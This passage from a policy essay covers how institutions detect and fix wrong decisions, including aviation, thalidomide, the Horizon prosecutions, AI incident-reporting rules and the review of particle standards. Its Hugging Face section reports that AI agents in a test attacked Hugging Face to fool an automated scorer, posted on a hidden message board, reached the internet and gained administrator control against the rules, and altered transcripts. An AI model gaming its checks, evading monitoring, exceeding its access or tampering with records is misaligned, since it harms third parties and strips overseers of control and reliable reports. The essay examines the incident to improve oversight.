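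The proof concerns only the form of the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They suggest that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, the month before OpenAI's engineers understood what the company's agents had done to Hugging Face. One incident doesn't prove that the letter was right, but it does show that a judgment based on the lack of significant harm so far can quickly become out of date.

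Businesses that buy AI face a smaller version of the same choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system now, running a pilot and waiting. A firm that waits stays flexible but learns nothing about how AI would work in its own organisation. A pilot lets it find out before committing, at a limited cost. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a series of decisions is not automatically an option. The firm needs a credible right to stop, a limit on its losses and a real decision to make later. A government technology trial that nobody could end in practice would not meet these conditions.

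Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer, as well as to find out whether it is safe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. The developer must also reach each level of capability no more than 12 months late. In his scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers must halve the danger nearly six times. That takes about 17 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research, and the whole project can last no more than 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can meet both requirements.

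Gan mainly proposes doing the safety research first and then repeating the original development schedule. In his scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a developer that starts a year late can keep to the old schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. In his most detailed version, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent at full speed to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The inputs come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. For the proposal to work, the delay has to produce a minimum amount of safety knowledge, so a regulator who promises both safety and speed is relying on an unknown quantity.

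Rivals can take away the option to wait. Gan represents them only through his deadline, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race itself. In that model, a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, yet a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop them from racing. A developer that expects others to go ahead faces much of the danger whatever it does, so it gains little by holding back alone. Quasi-option value is therefore a better guide for a government that can bind all the competitors than for any one of them.

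### The price of caution

The economists Charles Kolstad, in 1996, and Robert Pindyck, in 2000, pointed out that a policy to prevent environmental damage often makes firms spend money they can never recover. The OECD likewise notes that these costs may be as irreversible as the damage, because some equipment has only one use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology already in use has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful, in which case it causes a loss of 10 in each of two periods, and that a safeguard costing 7 would prevent the loss. Requiring the safeguard now is worth 0.4 × 20 − 7 = 1. Waiting one period to learn whether the technology is harmful, and requiring the safeguard only if it is, is worth 0.4 × (10 − 7) = 1.2, so the regulator should wait. If the safeguard cost 5, requiring it immediately would be better, by 3 to 2.

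The same reasoning that favours postponing an irreversible deployment can also favour postponing an expensive rule, so it isn't an argument for caution in general. A temporary reporting requirement involves little spending that can't be recovered, while a ban that closes an industry may disperse skilled workers whose expertise takes years to rebuild. Regulators should compare the unrecoverable losses on each side.

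Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning more can increase the best size of an early commitment as well as reduce it, depending on how that commitment affects later choices. Suppose that a technology has a 40 per cent chance of yielding 10 and will otherwise lose 10, and that a country can deploy it next year only if it builds a testing laboratory now, at a cost of 2. If no evidence is coming, the country should never deploy the technology, so the laboratory would be a waste of money. If the truth will come out next year, the laboratory gives the country a 40 per cent chance of gaining 10, which is worth 4, so the country should build it. Here the irreversible spending creates the option to deploy, so the rule that uncertainty favours doing less now is safe only if doing less leaves more choices open. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) similarly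 found that some standard conclusions need to change when people can choose how much to develop, not just whether to develop.

Delay also harms people. In the first example, waiting gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period if the technology is good, and the calculation assumes that a benefit in the second period fully replaces it. If the technology is a medicine, some of the patients it would have saved will be dead by then. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding that waiting gives up little has the same weakness, because they add up benefits over an indefinite future.

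In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will eventually die. He finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. When introducing the paper online, he warns that it leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake, along with other factors that a complete judgement would need. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, considers his own chances of reaching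 65 to be at stake.

Bostrom is right that the calculation should include the harm from waiting, and anyone who proposes indefinite delay would have to answer him. But a patient who agrees to surgery risks only her own life, while a developer of superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. His argument is also much weaker against a short delay that makes the technology considerably safer, because most people alive today would survive the delay and benefit from the lower risk.

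### Agreements that depend on not knowing

Waiting to learn more before deciding can remove some of the options. For example, a homeowner can buy fire insurance only while nobody knows whether the house will burn. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this to the period before an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving AI itself). It argues that some agreements that would benefit both sides are possible only while neither side knows who will come out ahead.

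Its main example is an agreement between the United States and China to share future resources. Each country begins with 10 units and has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is only as good as a guaranteed 100 units (the square root of 10,000 × 1), while an even split would give each country 5,000.

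If they wait until one country has a 95 per cent chance of winning, the gamble is worth about 6,310 units to the favourite, so it will refuse an even split. The two could still agree on a less equal division, but the weaker country would get at most about 3,690. Once the favourite is certain to win, it has no reason to share anything. An even split is possible only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

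This is an exception to the advice to wait, though the agreement would be hard to enforce. The country that pulled ahead would have a strong reason to break its promise, and no court could stop it. Forethought suggests that the two sides might grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by cheating once, or that they might jointly build AI systems to enforce the terms. It considers such agreements the most promising but also the hardest to bring about. In a comment on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a summary of the paper, Michael Dickens objects that two countries able to cooperate this closely should instead agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus on how to make it safe.

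People may also sign away something before they understand its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought therefore suggests testing whether people understand what they are signing, capping how much anyone can commit (perhaps at 10 per cent of their eventual claim) and providing ways to cancel agreements that were clearly unwise when made.

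Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter on the summary, would go further and have the parties agree only on general principles of exchange, leaving wiser people to settle the details later. That would keep much of the agreement correctable, but the division of resources probably has to be more definite, because a vague promise to be fair gives the weaker side little protection once it has lost. If the exit clause let a country leave on discovering that it was about to win, the agreement would not protect the loser either. Allowing exit only when the terms rested on faulty reasoning at the time of signing would let the parties correct a mistake and keep that protection, provided that someone they both trusted could distinguish such a mistake from a sound agreement that turned out badly for one side.

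## Finding out that a decision was wrong

Even a decision that would be easy to reverse stays in force until someone establishes that it did harm. Someone has to notice the harm and report it, someone else has to believe the report, and the report has to reach an authority that did not make the original decision. This last condition matters because complaints about a technology usually go first to the company that sells it or the agency that approved it, and both have reasons to prefer another explanation for the harm.

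### Air accidents

In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables, but the crew landed in Detroit and everyone survived. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that ground staff could close the door without locking it properly. Within a month it recommended a lock that made this impossible, and vents in the cabin floor so that a sudden loss of pressure in the hold would not break it. Only the Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, could order these changes. Its head settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which advised airlines to make a smaller modification. In March 1974 the same kind of door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board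 died. The manufacturer's records listed the modification as complete on that aircraft, but workers had not finished it.

Investigators had explained the fault correctly 20 months before the crash. But their recommendation went to the FAA, which had issued the certificate it called into question, and the NTSB was poorly placed to insist because both agencies belonged to the Department of Transportation. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) reports that critics afterwards accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. In 1975 Congress took the NTSB out of the department, stating in the law that no agency can investigate accidents properly unless it is independent of every other federal agency.

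When an airliner crashes today, the NTSB sends a team within hours. The FAA, the airline, the manufacturer and the unions help gather facts, because they know the aircraft best. They have no say in the conclusion, and McCray and colleagues note that FAA staff are not allowed to attend the deliberations on the probable cause. The board's members vote on the cause in public and send recommendations to whoever can act on them. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to reply to recommendations made to the department, and must give reasons for refusing any. Federal law also keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which separates the search for a cause from the argument over who should pay.

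The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its advice, but a Congressional Research Service report that McCray and colleagues cite found that the authorities had carried out more than 80 per cent of its recommendations, out of well over 10,000 across all forms of transport. This is a high rate for a body that relies on persuasion, but a new line in a manual counts as much towards it as a redesigned fuel tank, so a board could raise its rate by asking only for easy changes. Expensive recommendations can take much longer. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, the NTSB asked for measures to keep flammable vapour out of such tanks, but the FAA did not issue a final rule until 2008.

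Investigators also learn from near-accidents, if people are willing to admit to them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a ridge in Virginia, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The FAA then arranged for NASA to collect confidential reports of such incidents, starting in 1976. NASA has no power to punish pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation usually avoids a penalty.

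### Thalidomide and the reporting of side effects

A plane crash is obvious immediately, but thalidomide harmed children in the womb months before anyone could see the damage. By then, their mothers barely remembered taking the pill.

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957 as a sedative safe enough to buy without a prescription. Doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. From 1959 the company received reports of nerve damage in adults, and Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, described such cases in the *British Medical Journal* at the end of 1960. Meanwhile, German clinics were seeing babies with missing or severely shortened limbs. The condition had been so rare that most doctors had never seen it, and a doctor who saw one case had no reason to suspect a drug.

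Two doctors separately linked the birth defects to thalidomide. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered several affected babies in the first half of 1961 and noticed that their mothers had all taken the drug. He said that he told the distributor's Australian staff, but its London office took no action until late November. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz visited affected families with Karl Schulte-Hillen, a lawyer whose own son had the condition. Once Lenz suspected thalidomide, he questioned the mothers again, this time asking about it by name. Some had left it out of their earlier answers because they thought it too harmless to mention.

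Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and described his suspicion to a meeting of paediatricians a few days later. The company resisted, but a newspaper published the story on 26 November, and by the next day Grünenthal had withdrawn thalidomide in West Germany. The drug had been on sale there for just over four years, and only the last twelve days came after Lenz's call. Most of the delay was therefore in noticing the pattern, although an earlier response to the nerve damage would have limited the harm. More than 10,000 children worldwide were born with injuries from the drug. News of the finding also spread slowly. Canada let sales continue until March 1962, and Japanese companies did not begin a recall until that September.

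The United States did not approve thalidomide at the time. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company applying for approval for better evidence, and Florence's letter about nerve damage strengthened her doubts. She did not know about the birth defects. Her doubts were enough to keep the drug off the market because the company had to prove that it was safe, whereas Lenz had to show that a drug already on sale was dangerous. But the company had given samples to more than a thousand American doctors, and at least 17 affected children were born in the country.

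Governments responded with new requirements to test drugs and report their effects. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked and to tell the FDA about adverse reactions. In Britain, no agency had been required to approve new medicines. The country set up a safety committee in 1963 and, in 1964, the Yellow Card scheme, through which doctors report suspected side effects. The Medicines Act of 1968 made licensing a legal requirement. That same year, the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries.

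Pooling matters because it can reveal a pattern that no single doctor could see. Suppose, with invented figures, that a national database holds 200 reports about a new sedative, of which 10 mention limb defects, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 200 do. Analysts compare the two proportions:

reporting ratio = (10 ÷ 200) ÷ (200 ÷ 100,000) = 5% ÷ 0.2% = 25

In 2001, specialists who worked with the British data proposed taking a closer look at any drug and reaction with at least three reports and a ratio of two or more, if chance was an unlikely explanation. The calculation works even when nobody knows how many people took the drug. It cannot prove that the drug caused the reaction, and publicity can raise the ratio by prompting more reports.

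The weak point is that doctors have to send the reports in. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. McCray and colleagues explain why a busy American doctor might not report one. The doctor would have to infer from one patient that a drug was to blame, question a treatment they had chosen themselves and find time for the paperwork. Like the FAA in 1972, though on a smaller scale, the doctor made the decision and is also best placed to report that it was a mistake.

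The FDA faced the same difficulty as an institution. After Vioxx, a painkiller, and other drugs turned out to have serious side effects, the Institute of Medicine proposed 25 reforms in 2006. One was to strengthen the FDA's safety office and have it share authority over drugs already on sale with the office that approves new ones. Another was to review everything known about a new drug after five years on the market, an arrangement covered in McCray's survey of planned adaptation. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA more power to require safety studies after approval.

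### The Horizon prosecutions

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, across its branches in 1999. Independent subpostmasters ran most of the branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money the system showed as missing. Many noticed unexplained shortfalls soon after Horizon arrived and rang the helpline. Helpline staff told some of them that nobody else was having trouble. Subpostmasters paid the difference from their savings, borrowed from relatives, or signed off accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next morning. The Post Office then treated signing off those accounts as false accounting.

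More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. A change in the law made these prosecutions harder to defend against. Prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record once had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission advised that it was a burden with little benefit, and the repeal took effect in April 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it was not. This presumption saves time when the evidence comes from an ordinary breathalyser or cash till, but a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed the error logs, which Fujitsu and the Post Office held.

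In 2003 Jason Coyne, a computer expert, examined records from a branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, for a civil case and concluded that the Post Office's computer system was at fault. The Post Office settled with the subpostmaster on confidential terms, so other defendants did not learn of his findings. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, had no lawyer when the Post Office sued him over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, owed £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt.

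*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and a group led by one of them, Alan Bates, began to bring the cases together. The Post Office hired the forensic accountants Second Sight in 2012 and dismissed them in 2015, after they had criticised its conduct. In July 2013 the Post Office's own barrister, Simon Clarke, advised that a Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence in several trials had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting, but people already convicted did not learn of this advice until 2020.

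The subpostmasters noticed the problem at once, reported it repeatedly and eventually convinced journalists, accountants and a barrister. But correction stalled at the Post Office, which owned the accounting system, investigated the shortfalls, prosecuted the suspects and collected the money. The government owned the Post Office, but ministers regarded the complaints as an operational matter for the company. Nobody pooled the complaints the way the Yellow Card scheme pools reports of side effects, so each subpostmaster appeared to be an isolated case.

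A civil court finally resolved the dispute over Horizon. Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office with money from a litigation funder, and the court could order the Post Office to hand over documents. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He called the Post Office's defence of the original system "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The claimants settled for £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the funder.

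Even an official finding did not clear most of the people it concerned. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, but each person had to appeal, and many wanted nothing more to do with the courts. Courts had quashed fewer than a hundred convictions by January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about Bates's campaign. Within days the government promised legislation, and in May Parliament passed an Act quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its criteria. Scotland passed its own law. Some lawyers objected to a legislature overturning verdicts in bulk, which may have cleared a few guilty people, but the alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people with criminal records for years.

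Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained that its data was always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them. In January 2025, 25 years after the repeal, the government asked for views on changing the presumption about computers.

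### Duties to report AI incidents

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents so that officials don't have to go looking for them. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this approach to California's governor in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, along with protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They argued that even well-designed safety rules will miss some harms, and that regulators can learn from reports where they already have the power to act. They also warned that the threshold for reporting has to fit the purpose of the reports and should be open to revision.

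California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public can report incidents too. The definition has four parts:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death or injury
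- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025. The code of practice that many of them have signed gives them two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days for serious harm to health or property. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules.

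These duties require developers to send evidence to an outside authority, a safeguard the subpostmasters lacked. But the developer still has to discover the incident and decide that it qualifies. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, so the fourth part of California's definition is most likely to cover it. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their conduct from the automated scorer during a test of hacking skill, not deception. Whether this clearly raised the risk of catastrophe is a judgement that the company would make first. It is also uncertain whether the European duty applies, because the model responsible for most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

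### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the attack before OpenAI, the company responsible. It cut off the intruders on 13 July 2026 and announced the breach three days later. OpenAI's technical report describes what followed. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files that the attacking agents had collected, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating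 the same incident. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

OpenAI would probably have found the link without Hugging Face's announcement, because its investigators already had the stolen credentials. But it had missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were using a similar board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service, and took the service offline. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

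So OpenAI had observations that staff had reported and partly believed, but no one with authority put them together. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the monitoring failed to warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it has since improved its monitoring and begun to centralise its incident handling. However, the company was judging its own conduct, and Forlini points out that it left out the exact prompt it gave the agents.

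OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI's offices, originally planned as two. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

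Wijk and colleagues' main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's report presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions to a test. But according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had already worked out how to generate the required answers and believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built such a check. The explanation matters for the remedy because a company that thinks its agents were after answers might simply hide the answers better, which would not stop agents from tampering with the evidence of how they behaved.

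The investigators could not check everything, and some of the gaps are serious:

- They could not run new tests on the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had locked it away and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- Agents had altered small parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found no large-scale tampering but could not rule it out, partly because agents had gained control of the relevant systems before OpenAI copied the message board.
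- The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that took part in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators admit that they might not have detected a deliberate lie.

OpenAI also limited the scope of the investigation. Its agreement with the investigators covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded the earlier incidents, how far the agents had broken into its systems, how well its safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would help. METR had itself proposed a fuller kind of investigation, in which investigators would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. NTSB inquiries similarly go beyond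 describing a crash and make recommendations.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their findings. Air accident investigators don't face this pressure because they can investigate without being invited.

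### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had tested one of the two models before the attack. On 26 June METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, based mainly on remote access to the finished model and a version without its guardrails. The next day OpenAI's security tool raised its alert about the agents in the hacking test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The argument is convincing, especially for the research model, which outsiders would never have received for a pre-release test. Apollo tests AI models for deception and stands to gain from the arrangement it recommends, but that does not weaken its point about timing.

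In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. The terms offered to evaluators have become more generous since June, judging by METR's account of its earlier work, Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

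| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The model, a version without guardrails, and its raw reasoning | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Transcripts, messages and interviews about one incident | OpenAI could remove almost any non-public information |
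| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Anthropic cannot forbid publication but can ask for redactions in set categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

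Anthropic has done more to meet its pledge. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture would also act as evaluators. Accenture may do careful work, but it is a questionable choice because it would risk a valuable partnership with Anthropic by publishing a damaging conclusion. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with the firm. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

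OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get access to selected material for particular projects rather than an employee's general access. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an inspector. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least tell readers that it refused.

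That last restriction matters because employees often know where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, one of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Pilots report their own errors to NASA partly because they know in advance what they can say without punishment, and evaluators inside an AI company need staff to have the same assurance.

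Access also does not guarantee that anyone will act. OpenAI's own staff had far more access than any outsider in May and June, and they still failed to stop the tests. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have no influence on development decisions. No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit evaluators, or to answer them within a fixed time as the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB. By contrast, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model on the European market and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

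Apollo's six-person team has four months at OpenAI and will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. If the findings embarrass OpenAI and it changes its training or monitoring in response, the pledge will have led to a change that the company's internal alerts did not.

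## Reviews and expiry dates written into the rules

An agency can learn that one of its rules is wrong and still leave it in force for decades, because nobody is required to reconsider the rule. Legislators have two main ways to prevent this. They can order a review at fixed intervals, or they can make a rule expire on a set date unless someone renews it.

### How often agencies revisit their rules

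American presidents of both parties have told agencies to re-examine old rules, including Jimmy Carter in 1978, Ronald Reagan in 1981, George H. W. Bush in 1992 and Bill Clinton in 1993. McCray and colleagues found that only Bush's 90-day review left a public account of its results. Murray Weidenbaum, an economist who had advised on that review, still found it hard to name a specific change that resulted from it.

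In a 2010 survey, McCray and colleagues listed 32 federal initiatives to revise existing rules. They drew some from a report by two government lawyers and found others by asking officials. They then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had changed the substance of rules, not just the paperwork. More than half did not meet both conditions. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Another was a plan by the Federal Aviation Administration to ask the public to name the agency's three worst rules.

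They then looked for planned adaptation, which requires both a commitment to reconsider the rule and new evidence gathered for that purpose. Some agencies had dropped or rewritten rules without seriously trying to find out what the rules had done. Others had studied the effects of their rules but had not acted on the findings. The highway safety agency, for example, published a series of studies of how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust a rule.

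The five initiatives that passed were the reviews of air-quality standards, the air safety system built around independent accident investigators, the monitoring of drugs after approval, the nutrition standards for people, and the nutrition standards for animals. The nutrition reviews had lost their regular funding by 2010. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium went ahead only because nine government agencies, two of them Canadian, shared the cost.

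The search was informal and covered one country, so five out of 32 is not a reliable success rate. In all five, the people who assessed the evidence worked apart from those who decided whether to change the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders had imposed planned adaptation on the agencies. Congress ordered the air-quality reviews and made the accident investigators independent, and the push for stronger monitoring of drugs came from outside the Food and Drug Administration. They give less evidence of this for the nutrition standards, which the National Academies, a private scientific body, reviewed with government money.

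Agencies have some good reasons to resist reviews. Companies may not comply with a rule they expect the agency to soften soon, an agency that reverses itself can look weak, and few agencies have money to spare for reviewing old rules. It is harder to explain why outside groups don't demand reviews, since companies and campaigners often sue over new rules they consider mistaken. McCray and colleagues suggest that companies care more about stability than about having the best rule, while campaigners fear that companies would outspend them in every review. Kenneth Oye, who co-wrote the survey, added at a conference that established firms have already adapted to the existing rules and expect any revision to make them stricter (IRGC, *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation*, 2016). Nobody has tested these explanations, but they fit Pierson's argument that policies create their own supporters.

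The lack of a review also discourages research, because few funders will pay to study a question that officials consider closed. The evidence behind a rule that everyone regards as permanent therefore tends to go out of date. A scheduled review gives researchers a deadline for producing results that could influence the decision.

### Fifty years of particle standards

McCray and colleagues considered the air-quality reviews the most fully developed example. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air, including particulate matter, the mixture of soot, dust and droplets that people breathe in. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review each limit every five years, a detail that it added at the last minute while reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill. Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards*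 (2002) and the ruling in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026) describe the main steps:

1. EPA scientists summarise the research on the pollutant's effects.
2. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, checks the summary.
3. EPA staff set out the policy options, and the committee advises whether to change the limit.
4. The head of the EPA proposes a decision, takes public comments and issues a final rule. If the rule differs from the committee's advice in an important respect, the agency must explain why.
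5. Opponents can challenge the rule in a federal appeals court.

The limit must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when setting the limit. States can consider them later, when they decide how to meet it.

The table shows the annual health limit for particles over time, with dates from EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. Limits for different particle sizes are not directly comparable.

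| Decision | Particles covered | Annual limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Years since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | All suspended particles | 75 | – |
| 1987 | Up to 10 micrometres across | 50 | 16 |
| 1997 | Up to 2.5 micrometres, as an additional limit | 15 | 10 |
| 2006 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 15 (daily limit cut from 65 to 35) | 9 |
| 2013 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 | 6 |
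| 2020 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 12 | 8 |
| 2024 | Up to 2.5 micrometres | 9 | 3 |

The EPA's first limit on particles targeted visible smoke. Later studies linked illness most strongly to smaller particles, so the agency changed what it measured as well as how much it allowed. McCray and colleagues doubt that this would have happened as quickly without compulsory reviews. Congress also gave the EPA more money for particle research than the agency had requested, and the National Academies guided a ten-year research programme designed to answer questions for the coming reviews. By the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, clean air rules produced about three-quarters of the measured benefits of federal regulation, and controlling particles produced 90 per cent of those benefits, or roughly two-thirds of the total, although the uncertainty is large.

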